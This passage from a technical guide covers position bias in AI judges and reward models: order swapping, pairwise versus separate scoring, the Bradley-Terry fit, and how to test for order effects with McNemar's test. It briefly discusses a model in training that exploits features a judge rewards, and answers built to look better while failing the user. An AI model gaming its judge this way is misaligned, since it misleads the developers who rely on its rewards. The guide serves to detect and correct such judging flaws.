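| Random order | One | A single verdict can still depend on the draw |
| Both orders, averaging the log-odds | Two or more | Needs the judge's probabilities or many repeated verdicts |
| Both orders, recording conflicts as ties | Two | Leaves many close pairs undecided |
| Neutral labels | One | Removes the influence of labels, not of order |
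| An architecture that ignores order | One | Requires access to the inside of the model |

Random order gives each side the same chance of the favoured position, but the judge still makes more mistakes than it would without the bias. In the example with an advantage of 0.5 and a position term of 1, the better claim wins 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62 per cent for an unbiased judge. With a position term of 3, it wins only 52 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance.

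Averaging the log-odds from both orders recovers information that averaging verdicts may lose. In the colour comparisons in *Fragile Preferences*, models picked the same position at least 98 per cent of the time when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was set to zero. A vote across both orders would therefore have produced almost only ties. At a temperature of 1, repeated sampling revealed a significant preference for one of the colours in eight of the twelve sets of comparisons. *Fragile Preferences* therefore warns that averaging across orders or randomising them does not reliably correct the bias. This warning applies to single verdicts at low temperature, but less so when the designer can measure probabilities.

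*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise recording a tie. In the example with a position term of 1, independent verdicts in the two orders would agree on 42 per cent of pairs, and the better claim would win 73 per cent of those. The rule makes the accepted verdicts more accurate, but it records a tie on more than half of the pairs. Much of the disagreement comes from chance, since two verdicts in the same order would agree on only about 62 per cent of pairs.

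Zarei and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. They checked sets of three summaries for circular preferences, where a judge prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Among the sets in which every verdict stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped, at most 1.7 per cent were circular. But in the worst cases, only 117 to 161 of the 800 sets met that condition.

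A judge can also declare a tie itself. Zarei and colleagues let their judges answer "Equal" and had them reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent for every judge and layout. Telling a judge to ignore the order, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests, has weaker support. According to Labruna and colleagues, a study by Wang and others found that GPT-4 favoured the first answer and GPT-3.5 the second, regardless of the instructions.

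Document labels can also bias a judge. Fitch found that calling one document an official guideline or a recent update affected Gemma's choice about four times as much as the order did. Using "Document A" and "Document B" instead removes that influence, but the experiment's strongest position effect occurred with neutral labels. The letters may also introduce bias, since some models prefer the answer marked "A". If the first claim is always "A", an ordinary swap test can't separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position. Separating them requires varying the letters and the order independently, which takes four readings.

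Swapping the order also can't correct a preference for something in the claim itself. If a judge in the Rome dispute favours the word "Rome", it will do so in either order, and averaging will count that preference as quality. Fitch's design avoided this by also exchanging which document recommended which option.

Changing the model's architecture addresses the cause more directly. One method, which needs no further training, lets the tokens in each claim draw on the other claim. The model then orders the claims by how much attention it gives them, not by their position in the prompt. Swapping the claims should therefore leave the verdict unchanged, so a single reading is enough. But the designer needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide. The method also suits only claims that stand alone, which rules out debates with sequential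 turns.

### When random order is enough

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, recommend judging every debate in both orders. Their debates had simultaneous turns, so the judge could read the same arguments again with the speakers' places swapped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found position bias in their judges, but using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and reduced its variance only slightly. They concluded that randomising which answer comes first is enough, which halves the amount of judging.

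The disagreement arises partly because the two teams compared judging in both orders with different baselines. Kenton and colleagues report that when Khan's team used a single order, the correct answer always came first. This makes a judge that favours the first answer look more accurate than it is. Judging in both orders corrects the figure, but so does randomising the order, as Kenton and colleagues did. They also generated new debates for the reversed order, so their comparison changed the arguments as well as the positions of the answers.

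*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) helps explain why average accuracy hardly changes. When a pair has one correct answer and a judge changes its verdict after the order is swapped, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50 per cent over both orders. In a single order, the four judges tested were right on 60 to 69 per cent of the pairs where their verdict was stable and 47 to 51 per cent of the pairs where it flipped.

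Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs of claims and is right on 39 of them. On the other 40, its verdict changes when the order is swapped, so it is right on about 20 if the order is random. Its expected accuracy is 59 per cent whether it reads each pair once in a random order or twice, once in each order. Reading each pair twice reduces the standard error of that estimate from 4.9 to 3.8 percentage points, but using the 100 extra readings on new pairs would reduce it to 3.5. A designer who wants only the average accuracy should usually add more pairs instead of reading each one twice.

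But the second reading also shows which 40 verdicts depend on the order. This matters when a verdict decides whether to run a particular piece of code written by an AI system, because that verdict can be wrong even if errors balance out over many cases. The designer can withhold the 40 unstable verdicts or pass them to a stronger judge, and the remaining 60 are right 65 per cent of the time. Random order would leave the stable and unstable verdicts mixed together, including in any data used to train a reward model.

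The judge's confidence cannot reliably replace the second reading. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50 per cent confident when swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Its confidence fell on average, but in a quarter of these cases it was still more than 98 per cent sure. Verdicts that stay the same after the swap can also be wrong, as they were on 31 to 40 per cent of the stable pairs in *Will the Judge Flip?*.

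A designer can look for unstable verdicts without having the judge read every case twice. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained simple classifiers on a judge's internal activity during one reading, and these predicted flips better than information such as the verdict itself. A designer could then run a second reading only where a flip seems likely. *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) similarly adapts the number of repeated readings to each case, so that easy comparisons need fewer than close ones.

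## Judging answers in pairs or one at a time for reward models

Developers train a reward model on thousands of verdicts, and the combined effect of those verdicts matters more than the outcome of any one case. The judge can see two answers together and choose the better one (pairwise judging), or see each answer alone and score it (pointwise judging). Position bias between answers affects only pairwise judging, because in pointwise judging there is no second answer to come before or after.

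### How comparisons become scores

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs, although the finished model scores each answer alone. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

chance that the judge prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 2 points has an 88 per cent chance. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the judge's recorded choices as closely as possible. The chances depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer to a question would not change them.

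The formula leaves out the conditions under which each judgment was made. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that a reward model therefore fits an average of preferences formed under different conditions. Random disturbances average out as labels accumulate, but a consistent bias ends up in the reward. They propose this as a hypothesis about human raters under stress, but the same algebra applies to the order in which answers are shown.

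One reason to train on pairs but score answers one at a time is that scoring requires fewer judgments. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which takes this approach for generated images, notes that a group of G answers needs G separate scores but G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. For 16 answers, that means 16 scores or 120 comparisons, and 240 comparisons if the judge sees every pair in both orders. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tries to reduce the number of comparisons by choosing one answer at random from the group and having the judge compare each of the others with it. This takes only 15 comparisons for 16 answers, but the rewards depend on which answer was chosen.

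### What people prefer together and apart

People can prefer one of two options when they see them together and the other when they see each alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report the average offers in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*.

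| Candidate | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee argues that this happened because some qualities are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot. Seeing 10 beside 70 made the difference in experience obvious.

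Information about the scale can partly substitute for a comparison. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam score. Without information about the exam, average ratings rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew these were the worst and best possible scores, the average ratings were 3.0 and 8.3. In another experiment, on CD players, a reversal disappeared once people knew the usual range of a sound-quality figure. A judge who scores answers separately may likewise need to know what poor and excellent answers look like.

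Judging answers in pairs and judging them one at a time can both mislead. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together valued the larger one more. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people often choose by comparing options but then experience the result alone. A chatbot user usually reads one answer, so a difference that decides a comparison might not matter to that user.

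When people judge options one at a time, their judgments can also be only partly separate. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who rates several options in a row may remember the earlier ones and compare. If the judge is a model, a designer can prevent this by having it score each answer in a fresh context.

### AI judges in both formats

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared how much irrelevant features sway AI judges when they judge answers in pairs and when they score them one at a time. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering while keeping its content. The rewriting changed about 35 per cent of the preferences in paired judging, but only 9 per cent of those inferred from separate scores. The four judges, all Llama or Qwen models,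 read each pair in both orders, so a simple preference for one position does not explain the difference.

A judge could also achieve the lower figure by missing differences between answers. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Separate scores were identical for 85 to 93 per cent of the pairs, whereas paired judges declared ties on only 2 to 7 per cent, although the prompt allowed them. Ignoring style was correct here, but a scale from 1 to 7 can hide a small real difference just as easily. When the fault was larger, with one answer breaking an instruction and sounding assertive, separate scoring still usually identified the better answer, while paired judging became much less accurate.

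*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares the two formats on ordinary pairs and on deceptive pairs, in which one answer looks better but fails to do what the user asked. It also tests a hybrid called PrePair, in which the judge assesses each answer alone in writing, then compares the two with both assessments in view. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched human preferences.

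| Judge | Deceptive: separate | Deceptive: paired | Deceptive: PrePair | Ordinary: separate | Ordinary: paired | Ordinary: PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Separate scoring did better on the deceptive pairs, and paired judging did better on the ordinary ones. Ties may explain part of the difference on ordinary pairs, where separate scores were whole numbers. On another set of ordinary pairs, where Jeong and colleagues used fractional scores and allowed no ties, paired judging still led by 4 to 12 percentage points.

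Judges that compared two answers side by side often noticed the flaw that should have decided the verdict, but still chose the worse answer. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on deceptive pairs, and 64 of the explanations correctly described the worse answer's weaknesses. In another case, the user asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed many applications. The judge chose the list for its breadth when it compared the answers directly, but noticed that the user had asked for a single example when it first assessed each answer alone.

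The deceptive pairs are the better guide to what happens in training, because the model being trained will tend to find whatever features the judge rewards. Separate scoring does better on those pairs, but its lead shrinks with stronger judges. It fell from 16 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 with GPT-4o, which is itself now an old model.

Other comparisons also conflict on which format is better. *MENLO* (2025) had AI judges assess how natural answers sounded in 47 languages. Even with detailed grading rubrics, the judges identified the preferred answer more accurately when they saw answers in pairs, by up to 18 percentage points. Separate scoring was still 15 points behind on average when its prompt included worked examples. By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats overall, though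 one large model's judgments of coherence matched people's significantly better when it scored replies separately.

Much of this disagreement arises because paired judging is more sensitive to differences between answers, which helps only when those differences are relevant. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that one judge of speech recordings showed no effect of loudness when it scored them separately, but preferred the louder version 59 per cent of the time in direct comparisons. The comparisons revealed a real preference, but a designer would not want a reward model to learn it.

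Sometimes the answers being compared may hardly differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. When the model had to choose, it still picked winners, but it often picked different ones when asked again.

### Scores that drift and criteria that change

The main weakness of separate scores is that a 7 can mean different things. One rater may be stricter than another, or a judge may give low scores to every answer to a hard question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study a remedy that keeps the separate scores but trains the reward model on the differences between them. If two answers to a hard question score 4 and 6, and two answers to an easy one score 7 and 9, the difference is 2 for both pairs, which removes the shift in scores between questions.

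But the difference between two scores contains the random error of both. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Lee and colleagues prove that neither method is always better for linear reward models. Using differences helps when scores shift a lot from question to question, but raw scores can be more precise when those shifts are small.

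Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes a shift in the rater's scoring only if the shift is the same for both answers. If a rater becomes stricter after scoring the first answer, the difference between the scores still includes that change. *From Weights to Words* (2026) prefers paired judging partly for this reason, since the judge considers both answers at once.

Paired judging has its own kind of drift, because a judge may apply the same standard to both answers in a pair but a different standard to the next pair. For example, a judge might value brevity in a pair where one answer rambles and detail in a pair where one answer is thin. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders. In the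 easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers, while in the hard set one model wrote all six.

A judge's scores often disagreed with its own pairwise comparisons. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons matched on 78 per cent of pairs in the easy set and 42 per cent in the hard set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched on 69 and 33 per cent. The choice of format can therefore change the label for most close pairs.

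To test whether changing criteria caused the inconsistency, Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced disagreement between the two orders by 16.1 per cent, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make a consistent ranking by 11.0 per cent. The result supports their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra reasoning involved in writing a rubric, since extra reasoning made judges somewhat more consistent in a separate test. A rubric could also make a judge more consistent without making its verdicts more accurate, for example by rewarding length.

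Tripathi and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They had two Llama models rank three answers, then replaced one. The ranking of the other two reversed in 7 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the changed answer's position, although some reversals may have been random.

A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot represent criteria that change in this way. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73 per cent of the time. No three scores can place A above B, B above C and C above A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model learns none of the judge's preferences among them, even though the judge had a clear preference in each pair.

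### What position bias does to the learned reward

In the log-odds model of a biased judge, position bias shrinks the gap a reward model learns between two answers, even when their order is random. Suppose answer A is better than B by 1 on the log-odds scale, so an unbiased judge would choose it 73 per cent of the time. A biased judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer it reads first, so A wins 88 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. If the order is random, A wins 69 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8 instead of 1.

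*OSCAR* (2026) shows that when two answers are close in quality, leaving position out of the model multiplies the learned gap between them by 1 − D², where D is the first answer's win rate minus the second's when both are equally good. With a position term of 1, equally good answers win 73 per cent of the time in first place and 27 per cent in second, so D is 0.46 and the factor is 0.79. In *OSCAR*'s simulation, a position term of 4 reduced the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality from 1 to 0.08. A designer might mistake such a judge's position bias for a poor ability to tell good answers from bad.

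If every gap between rewards shrank by the same factor, the answers would stay in the same order, and the developer could scale the rewards back up. But the labels would still be noisier. For close pairs and a position term of 1, the developer would need about 1.6 times as many random-order comparisons as it would without position bias to detect the same difference in quality.

Position bias does more harm when it varies across types of question. If the position term is 1 for arithmetic questions and 3 for essays, a true gap of 1 between two answers shrinks to 0.8 in arithmetic and 0.2 in essays. Training would then reward better arithmetic much more than better essays, although the judge values both improvements equally.

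The learned gap also depends on how the developer turns verdicts into labels. The table uses a true gap of 1 and a position term of 1.

| Procedure | Learned gap |
|---|---|
| One reading in random order | 0.8 |
| Both orders, with conflicting verdicts counted as half a win each | 0.8 |
| Both orders, with conflicting verdicts discarded | 2.0 |
| Both orders, averaging the log-odds | 1.0 |
| Random order, with position included in the model | 1.0 |
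| Better answer always first | 2.0 |
| Better answer always second | 0.0 |

Discarding conflicting verdicts doubles the gap because A has to win twice to count as the winner. If the two verdicts are independent, the position terms cancel and the measured gap is exactly twice the true gap, whatever the size of the bias. *From Weights to Words* keeps only consistent verdicts before fitting a Bradley-Terry model. The doubling doesn't matter if the developer treats every pair alike, but it becomes a problem when some labels come from consistent double readings and others from single readings.

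To include position in the model, a developer can add the judge's position term to the difference between the two scores, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends. The developer must have recorded which answer came first. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that the term can be estimated because the same pair can appear in both orders. This method can't remove a preference for long answers, because an answer has the same length in either position.

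Random order keeps position bias from favouring any one source of answers. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always shows the new model's answer first. If the two are equally good, the new model still wins 73 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 1 in its favour. The reward model isn't given the positions, but it can detect features typical of the new model's answers, such as bullet points, and reward those. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the estimate of this false reward more precise. Even if the new model's answer comes first in only three quarters of the pairs, the false gap is about 0.5. A critic that always speaks after the proposer can gain a systematic reward in the same way.

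Some reward models still compare answers in pairs after training, so their position bias affects the rewards directly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 per cent on an instruction-following benchmark in the original order and 29.6 per cent with every pair reversed. Its average over the two orders is 52.7 per cent, close to guessing, but a test in the original order alone would have made it look fairly good. A gap this large is possible only if the better answer was in the same position in at least 73 per cent of the original pairs.

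An even split between positions over a whole training run can also hide temporary bias. The paired reward model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) favoured the second answer at first, and its average preference moved towards 50 per cent during training. But the preference kept varying between batches until the researchers added a correction for position bias, so some updates would still have favoured one position.

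### Scoring first and comparing the close cases

A designer can combine the two formats by scoring every answer separately and comparing only those with similar scores. In the first stage, the judge scores each answer in a fresh context against one rubric. The rubric describes a poor, a middling and an excellent answer, and the designer fixes it before the judge sees any answers so that the criteria can't change to suit a particular pair. A reference answer can also help. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding one raised the accuracy of separate scoring from 67.8 to 73.6 per cent on average for eleven open models, and from 80.0 to 81.7 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

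Suppose the question is whether Rome or New York is farther north, and why many people get it wrong. Two of the answers are Rome, with the latitudes and an explanation of the difference in winter weather. The first explanation is the Mediterranean's effect on Rome, and the second is the cold air that reaches New York. The third answer is New York, because of its snow. The judge scores them 9.0, 8.5 and 1.0 out of 10. The third is clearly the worst, so only the first two need to be compared directly.

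Scoring each answer several times shows which pairs are close. If the judge scores each answer four times and each average has a standard error of 0.4, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.57. The designer might then treat two answers as close if their averages differ by less than 1.1 points, about twice that standard error. For 16 answers, the scoring takes 64 judgments. If 20 of the 120 pairs are close, comparing them in both orders takes another 40, for a total of 104. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 240.

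In the second stage, the judge compares the close answers in both orders under the same rubric, and the designer averages the log-odds. The judge can also see its written assessments from the first stage, as in PrePair. Leaving out the scores is probably better, because a judge that sees its earlier verdict may stick to it. PrePair is a partial precedent for the whole procedure. It also separates assessment from comparison, but it compares every pair and does not use scores to select the close ones.

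Designers should test a tie option before relying on it. When Zarei and colleagues added only a tie option to the basic prompt, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference between orders less often. But it also often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, so total disagreement between the two orders rose from 42–46 per cent to 57–59 per cent.

Some close cases will remain undecided, and forcing a choice may only add noise. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compared AI judges against a known reward in a simulated moon-landing task and found that the judges were close to chance on near ties in every format. If the average log-odds is near zero, the designer can record a tie or leave the pair out.

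Other questions have no agreed answer, and changing the format does not help with those. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that models that gave fairly neutral answers to such questions took sides much more often as judges, whether they judged answers in pairs or one at a time. The designer may want people to decide how a reward model should treat these questions.

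The first stage can also misjudge pairs it treats as clear, so the designer should send a random sample of them to the second stage. If many verdicts change, the rubric or the threshold needs revising. The designer can also use this sample to put both kinds of label on one scale. If answers that score two points higher win about 88 per cent of their comparisons after correction for position, each point is worth about 1 on the reward model's log-odds scale.

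## How to test a judge for order effects before using it

Timing effects vary so much between models, tasks and prompts that a designer can't look up the best arrangement for a new judge and has to test for it on their own task. The test needs questions with known answers, a stored set of arguments, and enough verdicts to tell a real difference from chance.

### Preparing the questions and arguments

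The designer first collects questions like those the judge will face, including close cases, where order usually matters most. Some of these questions are used to adjust the judge's prompt and should stay out of the test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns that even informal adjustments, such as rewording the prompt after glancing at the judge's mistakes, fit the judge to those particular questions.

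Next, the speakers write one argument for each answer without seeing each other's, under a common word limit. Without the limit, a judge that prefers longer arguments would seem accurate if the correct ones happened to be longer. The designer stores the texts and reuses them in every condition, so only the presentation or chance can make the verdicts differ. Elasky and colleagues also held the proposer's answers fixed across their formats. They compared formats only on questions for which every format had produced a valid verdict, since a format that often failed to produce one on hard questions would otherwise look better than it was.

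The correct claim should come first in exactly half of the inputs. The easiest way to ensure this is to run every question in both orders.

### Changing one timing choice at a time

| Choice | Conditions to compare | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order | Both claims in one input, in each order | Texts, labels and final question |
| Presentation | Both claims in one turn, or one claim in each of two turns | Reading order, outside authorship, and a single verdict at the end |
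| Response timing | A probability after each claim, or only after both | Two turns in both conditions |
| Authorship | The first claim labelled as the judge's own answer, or as another participant's | Texts, turns and final question |
| Turn style | Simultaneous or sequential turns | Speakers, sides, and the number and length of speeches |

When the judge receives claims in two turns but shouldn't give an interim verdict, the designer can insert a fixed reply such as "Noted" after the first claim. Kim and Khashabi's two arrangements differed in several ways at once, including their instructions. A designer could move from one arrangement to the other one change at a time to see which change altered the verdicts.

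Each condition also needs some exact repeats, to show how often the verdict changes by chance. Separate choices may interact, so the designer should finish by testing the whole protocol as it will run in practice.

### When the order changes what speakers write

If the debaters speak in turn, testing for order effects requires running new debates instead of reusing stored arguments. Each question needs two debates, so that each side opens once, or four if the speakers are different models.

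The resulting difference is a total effect that combines the benefit of replying with any preference the judge has for the text it reads last. Subtracting the position bias measured on simultaneous debates separates the two only roughly, because the judge may treat a reply it reads last differently from an independent speech it reads last. The designer should therefore report the total effect and describe any split as an estimate.

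New debates also differ by chance. Holding some debates twice in the same order shows how many verdicts change only because the speakers wrote something new.

### What to report

Very different judges can have the same average accuracy of 70 per cent, as the earlier example of 80 and 60 per cent showed. The next three judges also average 70 per cent, and each was tested on the same questions in both orders.

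| Judge | Accuracy, correct claim first | Accuracy, correct claim second | Verdicts changed by a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 4% |
| B | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 40% |

Measuring accuracy by position reveals judge B's bias but not judge C's, because C's preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. Something like this may happen in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports significant position bias on 24 of 29 questions for both of its judges, but one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the first answer on only 17 of the 29, a split that could easily arise by chance.

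The share of changed verdicts also helps the designer choose a remedy. Judge C gives the same verdict in both orders on 60 of 100 questions and is right on 50 of those, or 83 per cent, so withholding its unstable verdicts would improve accuracy considerably. Judge A gives the same verdict on 96 questions and is right on 68 of them, or 71 per cent, so a second reading would barely improve its accuracy.

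The direction of the changes matters too. In the data from *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders on 794 pairs and the summary shown first in both orders on only one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. If the judge may declare a tie, the report should count four outcomes separately, as Zarei and colleagues do: the same winner in both orders, opposite winners, a tie in both orders, and a tie in only one.

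When the sides speak in turn, the designer should have each side open equally often and report how often the second speaker wins. For a critique, the designer should report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and its accuracy. The designer should check it separately for verdicts that favour the first claim and verdicts that favour the second. Suppose judge B always states 70 per cent confidence and judges 100 questions in both orders. It is right on 140 of the 200 verdicts, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy. But it is right on only 90 of the 140 verdicts that favour the first claim (64 per cent), and on 50 of the 60 that favour the second (83 per cent). The designer should not group the verdicts by the position of the correct claim for this check, because the judge doesn't have that information when it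 states its confidence.

The last measure is the amount of work each verdict takes, including the speakers' work and any human time. If the designer discards conflicting verdicts, this should be measured per usable verdict. Judge C would need 200 readings to produce 60 usable verdicts, or about 3.3 readings per usable verdict.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the designer wants to detect a difference between accuracies of 67.5 and 72.5 per cent. If each condition uses its own random set of questions, the number needed per condition is

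n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no difference, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 per cent power). The test needs about 1,300 questions per condition, or 2,600 in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

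Judging the same questions under both conditions usually reduces this number. Questions that the judge gets right under both conditions, or wrong under both, don't favour either condition. Only discordant questions do, meaning those it gets right under one condition and wrong under the other. If ψ is the share of discordant questions and δ is the difference in accuracy, then the formula that Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives in code becomes

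n = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

For a difference of five points, this gives the following approximate numbers.

| Discordant questions | Questions needed | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 620 |
| 20% | 630 | 1,260 |
| 30% | 940 | 1,880 |
| 42% | 1,320 | 2,640 |

In the last row, the outcomes under the two conditions are unrelated, so pairing reduces the number of questions needed but not the number of verdicts. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* uses the value of ψ in this case as its upper limit, and the difference between the two conditions as its lower limit. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 in 40 comparisons between models. Kotawala also warns that some common calculators are easy to misuse for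 paired designs. In one example, a plausible adjustment to their output gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

The discordant share is hard to guess beforehand, because some protocol changes alter hardly any verdicts and others alter about half. A pilot can estimate it. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, show that researchers can count the discordant pairs partway through a study and adjust its size without raising the false-alarm rate, provided they don't look at which condition is doing better. If 45 of the first 150 questions are discordant, for example, the designer would plan for about 940 questions and include those 150 in the final analysis. A very small pilot gives a noisy estimate, which can make the study larger than necessary.

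### A worked paired test

Suppose a designer gives the judge 640 questions both side by side and as a follow-up, with the following results.

| | Follow-up right | Follow-up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Side by side right** | 384 | 80 |
| **Side by side wrong** | 48 | 128 |

Accuracy is 464 out of 640 (72.5 per cent) side by side and 432 out of 640 (67.5 per cent) as a follow-up. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes of this kind, uses only the 80 and the 48. If the arrangement made no difference, each discordant question would be equally likely to favour either one. The test statistic is

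z = (80 − 48) / √(80 + 48) = 2.83

If there were no true difference, a result at least this far from zero would occur about 0.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.005). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points. Treating the same verdicts as two independent groups would give p = 0.051, and the designer might wrongly conclude that there was no reliable difference.

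The same test can detect a preference for one position. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split of 68 to 38 in favor of the second summary gives z = 2.91, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Software offers several versions of McNemar's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the version above or the slightly more cautious mid-p test. It advises against the exact test and the continuity-corrected version because both miss too many real differences. In one medical example with 22 discordant pairs, the mid-p test gave p = 0.035 and the exact test gave p = 0.053. The Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction for 25 or more, so its users may want to calculate the mid-p value separately.

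With few discordant questions, the test can detect only very lopsided effects. According to a calculation in *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, the exact test with 15 discordant pairs reaches 80 per cent power only if about 84 per cent of them favour the same side.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that order is harmless. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example with 500 questions, 10 per cent of them discordant, and a true difference of two points. The test would detect that difference only about a quarter of the time, and significant results would overstate it by a factor of 1.9 on average. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that on three of its four tasks, roughly half of its tests of individual judges were too small to detect an effect of the size they measured. Elasky and colleagues rightly described their two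 null results as evidence against a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points, not as proof that there was no gain.

### Repeated questions and multiple comparisons

If a judge answers the same 160 questions four times each, the 640 results aren't independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeated scores for each question and then analysing one difference per question. Because these averages can fall between right and wrong, the designer would use the mean difference and its standard error instead of McNemar's test. Repeats still help when verdicts are noisy. In one of Miller's 198-question examples, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour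 under test.

Answers to questions about the same passage also tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The designer should treat each passage as a unit, or collect questions from more passages.

Testing several timing choices increases the risk of a false alarm. If timing has no effect, four independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Holm's method corrects for this. The designer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the p-values are 0.005, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first counts as significant, because 0.02 is larger than 0.05/3. Chandrahas points out that the correction must cover every comparison the designer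 made, including any left out of the report.

If 20 per cent of the questions are discordant, the designer would need about 890 questions instead of 630 to keep 80 per cent power at the strictest of these thresholds. The designer can avoid this increase by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others only as exploratory. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that can analyse more than two arrangements of the same questions together and allows for differences in difficulty between questions.

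### Retesting after an update

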